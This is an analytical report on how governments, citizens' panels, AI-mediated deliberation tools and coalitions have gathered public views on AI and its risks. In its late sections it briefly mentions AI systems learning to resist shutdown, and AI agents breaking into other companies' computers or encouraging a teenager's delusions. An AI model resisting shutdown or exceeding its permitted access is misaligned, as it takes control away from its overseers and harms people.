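The lawmakers ControlAI briefed heard about AI from one campaign group in one meeting. Members of a citizens' panel usually get several days, more than one speaker and time to argue with each other before they recommend anything. Governments also invite written comments from anyone, which is cheaper, but most of the people who reply already follow the subject. Governments don't have to act on the panel's recommendations or the written comments.

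### How a citizens' panel works

Organisers of citizens' panels usually pick 30 to 200 people by lot, according to *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), which proposes letting such panels give or refuse consent to the use of a population's data. Nobody has to attend, so organisers invite a large random sample and then hold a second lottery among the volunteers. Panel members usually reach a high level of agreement.

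An assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025 chose its members this way. EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how it went.

The Swiss statistical office supplied 7,000 random addresses. Of the people who received a questionnaire, 734 answered, and 177 of those were willing and able to attend for four days. These volunteers were more likely than all respondents to have a university-level education (49 percent compared with 44) and less likely to place themselves on the political right (7 percent compared with 11). The organisers varied the volunteers' chances of selection so that the final 40 would resemble the population in age, sex, education and politics. This weighting can't fully correct for differences in interest in AI, though. Only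 about one in 40 of the people invited volunteered, and those who give up two weekends to discuss AI probably care about it more than most people do.

On the first day Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center, explained the history of AI, how it works and what resources it needs. Two members of the national parliament then discussed regulation and data security with the group. On the second day Salathé and Olga Baranova of the organisation CH++ gave more talks, with time for questions. Participants then worked in small groups with facilitators and sorted their concerns into eight clusters.

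They cut these to five issues on the third day and wrote proposals on the fourth, editing the text together on a large screen and voting where they disagreed. The centre counts 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, a label for work made by humans, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a task force against cybercrime.

None of the proposals deals directly with losing control of advanced AI, though the panel's general message calls for limits on AI systems' power to make decisions on their own. Yet in the survey before the assembly, 63 percent of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. Participants may have thought other problems more urgent, or doubted that Switzerland could do much about loss of control. They may also have heard little about it, since the centre's summary of the expert talks doesn't mention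 it.

### Panels in Belgium and Britain

Belgium used its presidency of the Council of the European Union in the first half of 2024 to convene a citizens' panel on AI. Wetherall-Grujić (2024), in *How Belgium is Giving Citizens a Say on AI*, reports that the organisers invited 16,200 people, more than 1,000 registered an interest, and 60 took part over three weekends. A third of the participants were aged 16 to 24. The participants set the agenda and chose six areas: the environment, defence and security, health, Europe's place in the world, work and education, and democracy and the media.

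The panel came too late to affect the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, because the European Parliament held its final debate on the act between the panel's first and second weekends. Maarten Demarsin, one of the organisers, hoped the findings would feed into the EU's later plans for AI, or that another country would hold a panel during its own presidency. Wetherall-Grujić's article came out before the last weekend, so it covers neither the recommendations nor any official reply. Participants were due to present their conclusions to policymakers on 25 May, which left the Belgian government, which had convened them, little time to act before its presidency ended about five weeks later.

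The British government commissioned the research company Ipsos to find out what skills people will need as AI spreads. *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Seaman, Bellamy and Radukic, 2026) describes a dialogue with 45 people. A recruitment firm chose them to reflect a cross-section of the public, and they met online for 13.5 hours over four weeks. After short presentations, they discussed AI in the home, entertainment, transport, education, healthcare and work, and predicted what would change in two, five and ten years. In the last session, they imagined they held the budget and chose how to spend it.

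Most participants did not expect to need new skills, because they thought AI products would keep getting easier to use. They wanted to know when a product uses AI, to be free to refuse it, and to have a human "switch off" if something goes wrong. Some said they didn't want robots to take control of humankind. They thought companies should label AI-made content instead of leaving the public to spot it. Many had not realised how much AI they already used, and some disputed that predictive text counts as AI.

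The report opens with a notice that its findings do not represent the government's views or policy. The researchers planned to take the participants' scenarios to workshops with people from the industries concerned, so the dialogue fed into more research first. The discussions apparently took place in mid-2024, and the government published the report in January 2026, when most of the period covered by the two-year predictions had already passed.

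### Who chooses what the panel hears

The British government asked about skills, but participants kept returning to control, privacy and choice. Seaman and colleagues acknowledge that people often found it hard to name the skills they would need, or to believe they needed any. The researchers therefore sometimes interpreted what participants cared about as a "skill". Participants could question the material and the choice of themes, but the government's question still shaped the findings.

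The briefing material matters at least as much. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* describes a Deliberative Poll, in which people answer the same questions before and after they study and discuss a subject. This one covered government use of AI to decide where refugees should live, run a welfare-to-work programme and help with parole decisions. Participants became more supportive of these uses as they learned about them. The Swiss participants also came to view AI more favourably.

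The audience at the Harvard event on extinction moved in the opposite direction, with its median estimate of the risk rising from 50 to 70 percent, according to Kestin and Soares. It didn't deliberate as a panel does, but it had also just spent an hour learning about AI, from a speaker who warned of extinction. Two groups can both become better informed about AI and end up further apart if one hears about faster parole decisions and the other about superintelligence.

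The Deliberative Poll compared participants with a control group, which gives good evidence that the event itself caused the change. But the control group took no part in the event, so the comparison can't show what effect a different briefing would have had. Testing that would require giving some participants a different briefing, such as one from lawyers for prisoners kept in jail because of an algorithm.

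Panel members can't easily tell what a briefing leaves out. The Swiss participants rated EPFL's team 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality. They could see whether the speakers were fair to the people in the room, but not which other speakers the organisers might have invited. The participants proposed lasting public funding for AI research and development, and named EPFL among the institutions that might need it. This may be good policy, and nothing suggests that anyone steered the panel towards it, but 40 people who had heard mainly from a trade union might have recommended spending the money on something else.

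Companies that pay for a panel can have a similar effect by choosing its subject. A company that sells AI agents has good reason to ask the public how the agents should behave, but much less reason to ask whether it should build them. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab runs an Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents with AI companies, according to Stanford FSI. Rob Sherman, a policy executive at Meta, says the forum helps companies develop products that respond to public opinion.

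Giving both sides equal time is only a partial remedy, because someone has to decide what the sides are. One session with a researcher who expects extinction and one with a researcher who dismisses it would leave out most of the field, including researchers who put the risk at a few percent. It would also leave out people who think the real danger is a handful of companies gaining too much power.

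The Belgian panel had an oversight committee, which helps if its members disagree about AI. Organisers could also publish a briefing that people from opposing camps have approved, and let participants call their own witnesses. I would also draw two panels from the same pool of volunteers and give each a briefing from a different team. If both panels made similar recommendations, lawmakers could have much more confidence in them.

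### A proposed assembly on frontier AI

The panels in Switzerland, Belgium and Britain dealt with AI in general or with its everyday uses. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a larger American exercise, an October 2025 Deliberative Poll with 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, plus control groups of 273 and 67. The participants discussed an even narrower topic, a Colorado law on algorithms that help decide who gets a job, a home or medical care. The law doesn't cover generative AI, so the discussion had little to do with the systems that people fear losing control of.

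*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), by the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, Audrey Tang, proposes an assembly on the most advanced AI systems. They start from September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for slower progress on these systems. Neither company can safely slow down alone, and neither can the United States or China.

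Landemore and Tang compare this to a stag hunt in game theory, where a group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Nobody prefers the hare, so the hunters need only a good reason to trust each other. For AI, Landemore and Tang say, this requires a way to verify that everyone is keeping to the agreed pace, and a witness whom all parties believe. An assembly of people from around the world, independent of companies and governments, might reassure a rival government in a way that evaluators invited by the companies can't.

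The argument assumes that everyone would rather slow down together than race. A government that expects the first superintelligence to give it lasting dominance may want to race even if it is certain that its rivals would slow down, and in that case trust doesn't help. An assembly could decide what pace would be acceptable and say publicly that a country had broken its word, but it would need technical inspectors to find out what is running in a data centre. The choice of experts to brief the assembly would also become a diplomatic dispute, because Washington and Beijing would each want to approve them.

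### Written consultations in three countries

Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared three written consultations on AI.

| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Responsible AI | AI models that anyone can download | A national AI roadmap |
| Open for comment | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 |
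| Submissions | 510 | 326 | 73 |
| Largest group | Individuals, 36% of the 447 published | Individuals, 74% | Academics, 57.5% |
| What followed | Interim response in January 2024 | Report in July 2024 | Final roadmap six days after closing |

Aaronson and Moreno point out that less than one percent of each population took part. The share was in fact far below one percent, as Australia received about one submission for every 50,000 residents and the United States about one for every million.

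None of the three governments advertised widely. Colombia's science ministry announced its consultation on social media five days before it closed. The ministry had released the draft roadmap two days before the consultation opened but didn't attach it to the announcement, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find. American officials publicized theirs mostly through speeches at Washington think tanks and a notice in the government's official journal. They asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few.

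Australia tried harder to consult the public. Besides accepting written comments for two months, it held a virtual town hall with 345 participants and 11 smaller meetings. It may also have helped that, during the consultation, a public inquiry reported on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from people on welfare.

Aaronson and Moreno give much more detail on who commented than on what the commenters said. Anonymous American commenters strongly favoured open models, and some respondents to Australia's consultation asked for specialised oversight of AI. Without a fuller account of the comments, it is difficult to judge how far each government's policy departed from them.

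Aaronson and Moreno rated the governments on a scale of public participation that runs from informing people to letting them decide. They concluded that all three governments informed and consulted the public and acknowledged its comments, but none was "responsive". The head of the American agency said it had "listened to concerns" but did not say what they were, and the agency's report did not show how the comments had influenced it. Colombia claimed that citizens had improved the roadmap, but the final version kept the structure and content of the draft. When Aaronson and Moreno asked about this, the ministry replied that its staff had analysed the comments carefully and incorporated the relevant ones.

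This verdict seems right for Colombia, where anyone can compare the two versions, but it is harsh on Australia. The Australian government published an account of what people had told it and linked their concerns to specific measures. It also responded to calls for oversight, though only in a small way, by setting up a temporary expert group on rules for AI, which worked until September 2024. Aaronson and Moreno report all this but still call Australia unresponsive because the comments did not really change its policies.

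It is hard to judge whether governments respond, partly because "responsive" can mean that officials explain what they did with the comments or that the comments changed the policy. We can check for an explanation by reading what the government published. It is much harder to tell whether comments changed the policy when a government asks for them before it has drafted anything, as Australia and the United States did. An agency might follow the comments without crediting them, or credit comments that agreed with what it had already planned.

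A government also shouldn't simply do what most respondents to a consultation want. Companies and business associations sent about 30 percent of Australia's published submissions, and a campaign group could easily outnumber them by having supporters send a form letter. It is reasonable to expect officials to say which suggestions they rejected and why. Aaronson and Moreno cite research by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that found only 32 percent of people thought their government would be likely to adopt opinions from a public consultation.

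### Whether Congress follows public attention

Few people answer consultations, but politicians may still notice what the public is talking about. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) tested this on American data from 2017 to 2019: 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles. Schiff used keywords to find the tweets and articles about ethics, about innovation and the economy, or about competition with other countries.

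The first analysis measured how much more Congress tweeted about AI in weeks when the public tweeted about it one standard deviation more than usual. The p-value is the probability of finding a link at least that strong by chance if no link existed.

| Subject of the tweets | Increase in Congress's tweets (%) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 22.4 | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 20.2 | 0.015 |
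| Ethics | 13.1 | 0.149 |
| Competition | 3.7 | 0.733 |

Comparing tweets from the same week can't show which group raised AI first, so Schiff also used vector autoregression, which predicts how much each group will say about AI from how much all three groups said in the previous two weeks. Public attention helped predict attention in Congress, accounting for about 9 to 10 percent of its variation, but Congress's tweets did not help predict the public's. The public also led Congress on innovation, but not on ethics or competition.

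The order of the tweets is weaker evidence of influence than it seems, because the public and Congress may both be reacting to the same event. If a company releases an impressive AI system on a Monday, enthusiasts might tweet about it within the hour, while a congressional office waits for a hearing the following week. The public's tweets would then predict Congress's without causing them. Schiff warns against reading the results as proof of cause, but thinks that few influences besides the media and the public would bring AI to politicians' attention. I doubt this, because lobbyists and government agencies do too.

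The estimated effect for ethics was also 13 percent, and the data are too sparse to show that this was really smaller than the 20 percent for innovation, so the result does not show that the public had no influence. The trends over the three years are better evidence. Ethics rose from almost none of Congress's tweets about AI to about half, but only from 5 or 6 percent to 8 percent of the public's. Members of Congress apparently took up the ethics of AI for some reason other than public discussion on Twitter. They may have heard about it from researchers, campaign groups or the press, which would fit the email experiment, in which ethical messages did as well as economic ones.

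People who put #AI in their tweets are also unrepresentative of the public. Many presumably work in technology or invest in it, which would explain why they preferred to discuss innovation. The study ends three years before ChatGPT was released, and it measures what politicians talked about rather than how they voted.

### Using AI to hear from more people

The political scientist James Fishkin describes a "trilemma" between equality, mass participation and careful deliberation. A referendum gives millions of people an equal vote but doesn't make them think the question through. A citizens' panel achieves equality and careful deliberation, but only for a few dozen people. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI could make deliberation possible for far larger groups. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, and several helped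 build their main example, the Habermas Machine.

This system is designed to help small groups find common ground. Each member writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system counts the predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the winners. Members criticise the chosen statement, and the system revises it. In experiments, people preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

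Those groups had at most five members, who never spoke to each other. For a thousand people, Tessler and colleagues suggest forming 100 tables of ten, grouped into ten clusters, and finding common ground first within each table, then among the tables in each cluster, and finally among the clusters. They warn that large groups might get bland statements, and that it would be hard to check whether the system had invented some of the opinions. The second model may also be worse at predicting the views of people who write in non-standard English.

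The Habermas Machine doesn't check whether the opinions it combines are well informed. If five people believed that AI can be dangerous only if it becomes conscious, the machine could produce a statement they all liked without correcting the mistake. Tessler and colleagues propose that a separate AI assistant could supply facts, but someone would then have to choose the assistant's sources, just as someone chooses a panel's witnesses.

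*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which an AI agent interviews a person about their views, then represents them in a discussion with other agents, while another AI system drafts the policy. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, developed the method on simulated people with life stories written by a language model.

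In 1,000 discussions about how to govern swarms of AI agents, every group of these simulated citizens agreed at the earliest possible moment, so the researchers switched to a task that forced disagreement: dividing a budget between competing priorities. Across 5,947 of these budget discussions, agents got more of what the person they represented wanted if they wrote longer messages, cooperated less or spoke later. The choice of language model also made a difference. Somebody who knows how to instruct an agent could therefore gain more influence than somebody who doesn't.

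Anthis and colleagues then tested the method on 746 real people, who also tried two alternatives. On a ten-point scale, participants gave an average of 7.6 to joining the discussion themselves, 6.9 to sending an agent and 6.1 to telling their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy. According to the paper's abstract, agents closed 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and joining the discussion. That figure comes from a different questionnaire, and on the ten-point scale agents closed only a little over half the gap. Participants who joined the discussion argued with four AI agents, so the experiment didn't compare agents with a real citizens' panel.

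The main objection to simulated citizens is that they can't consent and don't learn. A panel's recommendations carry weight because people who will live with the results have agreed to them. A simulated 60-year-old nurse hasn't agreed to anything, and no real nurse can withdraw what it said. A language model can simulate a change of opinion, but nobody understands AI any better as a result. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* summarises a workshop where participants heard that citizens' assemblies work because people reflect, listen and change their minds. In this view, AI is more useful for improving that process than for adding participants.

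The objection applies less strongly to an agent that represents a real person, who can at least agree to send it. Participants in the experiment evidently reconsidered their choices, changing their own budgets by an average of 13.9 percentage points after an agent spoke for them and 15.4 points after speaking for themselves. But as Anthis and colleagues acknowledge, the person isn't there to change their mind during the discussion, so the agent keeps defending the views they held at the interview. The researchers want agents to amplify human input rather than replace it.

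They also suggest that agents could discuss confidential information that companies and governments can't share with the public. This would be useful for AI safety, where much of the evidence is private. But people couldn't see why their own agent had agreed to a compromise, and those who already distrust AI companies would find that hard to accept.

In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore proposes starting with a quick round of consultation by AI. Chatbots with about a billion users each would ask people what they want from AI and what it should never do. The answers would produce a draft of global principles within months. People would then correct the draft in online discussions, and citizens' assemblies in every country would follow. Landemore recognises that the chatbots could distort the results, citing an Economist investigation which found that leading models'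 values are often more extreme than those of the average person in the 88 countries it compared them with.

Team Mirai, a Japanese political party, limits this by accepting an AI summary of a citizen's experience only after that citizen has confirmed it. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues for such tools but concedes that they have so far worked reliably only in carefully designed settings.

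Better tools won't help if the people who commission the exercise ignore the answers. In 2023 Anthropic and a partner organisation collected principles for a model from about 1,000 Americans, and a model trained on them was less biased in some areas. But Landemore notes that when Anthropic published new principles for Claude in January 2026, a small internal team had written them with a few outside experts and the model, without asking the public. Colombia's ministry had only 73 comments, which a few officials could have read in a day without AI.

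## What coalitions have done to inform the debate

A coalition can talk to the public about AI without waiting for a ministry to ask for comments. Its members also disagree, which could make it more useful than a campaign group with a single message. It could offer a reporter asking about superintelligence both a worried researcher and a sceptical one. Its members could agree on definitions of terms such as "loss of control" and publish a list of their disagreements. They could also reach people through local bodies they already trust, such as libraries, churches and trade unions.

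Coalitions on AI have done little to inform the debate so far. Most have used the variety of their members to attract attention, which is easier than using it to explain a disagreement.

### The AI Parade in Dutch libraries

The Netherlands AI Coalition started in 2019 and had about 500 partners by 2023, including companies, public authorities, research institutes and civil society groups, according to TNO Vector's *Working on the future of artificial intelligence in the Netherlands* (2023). Its main purposes are to speed up AI development in the Netherlands and to connect Dutch AI projects.

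The Netherlands AI Coalition's "AI Parade" toured public libraries in 2022 and 2023. The coalition chose libraries because anyone can walk in. A fifth of Dutch residents are library members, and the libraries receive about 62 million visits a year. Each participating library was to spend a month on AI, with an exhibition, workshops and dialogue sessions that its own staff had trained to lead. The national library developed the exhibition, and local libraries planned the rest with local partners. The interior ministry paid part of the cost.

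The libraries used this freedom in different ways. University of Twente's *AI Parade Kick-Off* describes the opening in Zwolle, where children discussed the development of AI on a panel with scientists. Groningen staged a theatre show about living on after death through AI. A library in Brabant reached people who had not come for the technology by giving a talk on ChatGPT to a creative writing group that already met there.

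In Computer Weekly's *Netherlands coalition aims to demystify artificial intelligence*, the coalition's Náhani Oosterwijk promised to ask residents how they wanted to live with AI and to pass their answers on to members in nearly every sector. But Stefan Leijnen, an AI professor who also worked for the coalition, told the magazine that AI "is a development that will not be stopped or reversed". Researchers found the same assumption in newspapers in three countries. This assumption rules out one of the main questions in the debate on AI risk, whether companies should build some kinds of AI at all.

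The coalition hoped to engage a million people and planned to visit 35 libraries. Digitaal Burgerschap's *AI inspiratiegids*, a guide for librarians from a Dutch programme on digital citizenship, puts the number that took part at 24. It also summarises what visitors reported in questionnaires and on comment boards:

| What visitors reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Knowing more about AI's influence on society | More than two thirds |
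| Understanding AI's effects on daily life and its ethical questions better | About 60% |
| Knowing more about technology companies' influence on AI | Just over half |
| Being more critical of new technology | About half |

The coalition had promised to measure the tour's reach and impact carefully and publish the results, but no evaluation fuller than the guide's summary seems to be available. The summary doesn't say how many people answered, or give a total to compare with the target of a million. It also relies on visitors' own judgement of what they learned. Even so, if half the visitors became more critical of technology, the Parade did more than advertise the coalition's members.

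One library had small audiences at first, but growing news coverage of AI brought in more people. Campaigners usually hope for the opposite effect, that public engagement will improve news coverage. Another library found that debates attract people who already know a lot, while practical titles such as "Writing with AI" attract others. Some visitors attended several events, so counting visits would overstate the number of people reached. Many libraries struggled to attract young people and those who read poorly.

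Some library staff also knew as little about AI as their visitors. People trust libraries to be open to everyone and to have nothing to sell, but that trust doesn't qualify staff to judge claims about superintelligence. The guide's examples of risk are a self-driving car that can't read road signs and a robot that mishears its owner. A coalition that wants libraries to discuss loss of control would have to send them people who can explain it, preferably people who disagree with each other.

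### One sentence in May 2023

The Statement on AI Risk was much shorter and reached far more people. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, published it on 30 May 2023. The 22-word statement calls for the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, then an AI researcher at Cambridge, had proposed a single sentence because more people could agree on it than on a long letter.

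Hundreds of people signed, including more than 100 professors of AI. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among the signatories. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) lists four Anthropic leaders who signed, including chief executive Dario Amodei.

CAIS said that experts still found it hard to speak openly about the most severe risks of AI, and that it hoped its statement would change this. The statement made this easier, because a researcher who had kept quiet for fear of sounding foolish could now point to famous colleagues who had signed it. ControlAI later used the list of signatories to open its meetings with British parliamentarians.

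The warning did less to give journalists a range of experts. Its signatories included philosophers, climate writers and specialists in nuclear disarmament, but the *New York Times* headline attributed it to "industry leaders" and the *Washington Post* to "tech leaders". Readers therefore learned that the people building AI were afraid of it, which is newsworthy but also invites the suspicion that they had something to gain.

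Politicians replied within days. Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". The White House press secretary said the country had to reduce the risks of AI to seize its opportunities. Neither reply committed a government to anything. Other events that spring were also drawing political attention to AI, including an open letter that called for a pause in AI experiments, so it is hard to credit later policy to this one-sentence statement. No one measured what the public understood by it.

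### Thirty-three principles

A much longer text, the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), followed in March 2026. The institute brought together unions, religious groups, conservatives, progressives and organisations worried about extinction, who drafted the text in several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. The declaration contains 33 principles under five headings, from keeping humans in charge to making AI companies accountable.

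The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* shows the logos of more than 40 organisations, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, ControlAI and Pause AI. The institute's press release, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), lists individual supporters ranging from Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

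Some of the principles are specific enough that a legislator could start drafting from them. One would prohibit superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that people can build it safely. Others would require tests of chatbots' effects on suicidal users, or create criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause a catastrophe. Other principles are too vague to guide anyone, such as the demand that AI development should create "authentic value".

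The declaration is also misleading about loss of control in one place. An AI system can learn to resist shutdown without anyone intending it, as ControlAI had to explain to parliamentarians. But the declaration requires developers not to design AI systems so that they can resist shutdown, and a reader would naturally conclude that a reckless engineer has to build in the resistance. A technical member of the coalition could have fixed this with a few more words.

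Signatories agree only "with the spirit" of the principles. This is probably why so many could sign, but a reporter can't tell whether the teachers' union supports a ban on superintelligence or joined because of the principles on children. The coalition could have helped lawmakers by publishing a table of which organisations endorse which principles, although this might have shown that few members cared about some of the principles.

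News coverage focused on the alliance itself. The headline of Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) is about who signed, and the article mentions that there are 34 principles. A list that long is hard to report, and a journalist with 600 words will understandably use them to describe Bannon and labour unions being on the same side.

The organisers also commissioned a poll. Hardin reports that 83 percent of respondents agreed that "Humanity must remain in control of AI", the most popular principle. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* reports that 89 percent of Kamala Harris voters and 73 percent of Trump voters chose human control over fast development with light regulation. This suggests that the coalition's breadth reflects real agreement among the public. But respondents didn't have to give anything up to choose human control, and the organisers were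 testing their own slogans. The poll shows that people liked the principles, but it doesn't show that the declaration taught anyone about them.

### A statement against one company

On 18 November 2026, the day before shares in Anthropic began trading, CAIS organised another statement. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, yet is racing "to build it first". It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

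About 430 people had signed by the following evening, according to *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026), an article on the Swiss news site watson. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), an issue of CAIS's own newsletter, reported more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November.

The signatories have very little in common. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, signed along with three leaders of PauseAI, which wants companies to stop. Émile Torres, a philosopher, had criticised the 2023 statement as a product of ideologies popular in the technology industry, but signed this one. Krueger signed both statements, as did Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. Anthropic's leaders had also signed the 2023 statement, which came from the same organiser.

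*'Not a safe AI company'*, an article by Constantin (2026) on the news site The Next Web, quotes Dan Hendrycks, the head of CAIS, as saying, "People in this coalition disagree on almost everything." The statement would have been more informative if CAIS had explained what the members disagree on. Verdon and PauseAI would presumably give opposite answers about what Anthropic should do next, but the text includes neither.

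People who think Anthropic sought too much regulation and people who think it sought too little can both sign the statement's charge that the company "lobbied for self-serving regulation". Supporters of open-source AI can take this to mean that Anthropic wants rules that would burden its smaller rivals. Yet Constantin reports that CAIS, in explaining its case, accused the company of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

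Readers can check other parts of the statement, such as CAIS's claim that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Whether Anthropic is "a safe AI company" is harder to settle, because the statement doesn't define the term or compare Anthropic with its competitors. A company could have weakened its promises and still be more careful than the others. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the statement, criticizes the gap between the company's safety branding and its conduct. This accusation is narrower than the title and easier to support.

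Several AI companies share Anthropic's defence for building dangerous technology. Nate Soares, another signatory, writes in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (published as So8res, 2026) that the leaders of these companies believe they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. Soares does not claim to know whether that is moral, but he argues that anyone who takes on this responsibility must also do everything possible to change the situation that forces the choice. A supporter could cite Amodei's September call for slower development as evidence of such an effort, but Soares and the other signatories think it falls far short.

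The timing gave reporters a reason to cover the statement, and they could build a headline around the prizewinners who signed it. The Next Web led with the Nobel and Turing laureates. However, a Fields Medal in mathematics doesn't make someone an expert on how an AI company manages risk. Reporters would learn more about that from signatories who study AI safety at universities, such as Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell.

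Anthropic's share sale went ahead and raised more than $81 billion. Investors care mainly about profit, so we can't infer from the sale whether the statement changed what the public or lawmakers think of the company, and nobody has published a measurement of that.

### Breadth and precision

The three texts show that a coalition can choose what to be vague about as it grows. Each is precise about some things and vague where precision would have driven signatories away.

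| | Statement on AI Risk (2023) | Pro-Human AI Declaration (2026) | Statement on Anthropic (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | One sentence | 33 principles | Three sentences |
| Danger | Extinction | Many, from addictive chatbots to superintelligence | Self-improving AI that escapes control or concentrates power |
| Who is responsible | Nobody named | AI companies in general | Anthropic |
| What should happen | The world should make the risk a priority | Dozens of rules and bans | People should "reject" Anthropic's attempt to gain power |
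| What signatories left open | Cause, likelihood and remedy | Which principles matter most, and who supports each | What Anthropic or a government should do instead |

The heads of AI companies could sign the 2023 statement because it blamed nobody and asked for no particular law. If it had called for a licence to train large models, some of them would probably have dropped out, along with researchers who distrust regulation. The coalition behind the declaration stayed together by adding principles until every member had a reason to sign. The statement on Anthropic united people against a shared opponent, so they could make a sharp accusation without agreeing on a policy.

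Of the three, the declaration is the most useful to a lawmaker because it contains actual proposals. The 2023 statement is the easiest to remember and the least likely to mislead, because it claims so little. None of them explains how AI could escape human control or defines its main terms. Constantin had to add a definition of recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) for readers of The Next Web.

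Organisers could keep a statement short and publish a second page on which signatories give their own view of the likelihood of a catastrophe, its most likely cause and the remedy they favour. Answers from even fifty of the people who signed the 2023 statement would have shown reporters that they agreed on the danger but not on its size. This would be easy to do. The main drawback is that opponents would quote the disagreements, but opponents of the statement on Anthropic can already find such disagreements by looking up the signatories.

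### Whether to join people with other worries

People who fear that AI could cause human extinction disagree about whether to work with those who fear job losses, data centres or chatbots that harm children. Supporters of broad coalitions think the other concerns strengthen the demands that all these groups share. For example, a union trying to protect actors from digital copies and a safety group trying to prevent loss of control of AI can both support independent testing and legal liability for developers. Unions and churches also have millions of members and know their local representatives, while AI safety groups are small and new.

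Opponents warn of alliances, which some call "conflationary", in which people unite behind a phrase because each gives it a different meaning. "Human control of AI" could mean that a doctor approves an AI's diagnosis or that nobody builds a system able to outwit its makers. The alliance lasts only until a government asks what it wants, and the resulting law may be the wrong one. For example, if public anger about electricity prices leads to a limit on data centres in Ohio, companies can build them in Texas, and the risk of losing control of AI remains much the same.

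A second objection to broad coalitions is that talking about present harms makes superintelligence harder to explain, unless the speaker shows how the two are connected. Many people who hear the word "superintelligence" picture a slightly better chatbot. Critics say they already struggle to convey that companies are trying to build something far more capable than any human, and that nobody knows how to control it reliably. The measures they think would help are also drastic, such as an international pause or strict limits on private ownership of AI chips. They don't expect politicians to adopt such measures for any reason other than a fairly accurate understanding of the danger.

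This second objection is persuasive when the demand is a pause, which would be very costly and would need support that survives the first lobbying campaign against it. Opponents would point out that a pause does nothing for a worker whose employer is using existing AI. The objection is much weaker for modest rules. Lawmakers don't have to believe in superintelligence to require companies to report serious incidents, and those reports would also help people who do believe in it. A broad coalition therefore suits demands that would address several concerns at once.

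Some groups that work on current harms also distrust those that focus on future risks. In 2023, Human Rights Watch was among the critics who wanted scientists to concentrate on known harms instead of speculating about future ones. Hendrycks answered that bias, misinformation and cyberattacks were also urgent, and that societies can manage several risks at once. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on readers mostly support him. But a coalition has limited time and can get only so many meetings with ministers, and a small group concerned with facial recognition could reasonably fear that a richer partner will decide how to use both.

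Coalition members can reduce the confusion by linking harms to loss of control only where the connection is real. A chatbot that encourages a teenager's delusions and an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers both have that connection, because in each case the developers failed to get the behaviour they wanted, and listeners can examine it. Rising electricity bills have no such connection, so a campaigner who used them to argue against superintelligence would be changing the subject.

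### Do warnings serve the companies?

One of the oldest criticisms of extinction warnings is that they advertise AI, because investors will want a share of any technology powerful enough to end the world. Critics of the 2023 statement made this argument and noted that people who signed it went on funding and building AI.

A related charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that govern it for its own benefit. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, accuses large AI companies of calling AI dangerous in order to block free open-source models that compete with their products. His *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* supports a White House proposal to stop states from limiting AI development.

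These charges fit the company heads better than the other signatories. Most of the professors on the 2023 list had no AI company to promote. The companies also don't exaggerate the risk consistently. Soares reports that when the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September 2026 whether AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject, and later said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". The largest share sale on record was two months away, and someone using fear of extinction to sell shares would have been unlikely to pass up that opportunity.

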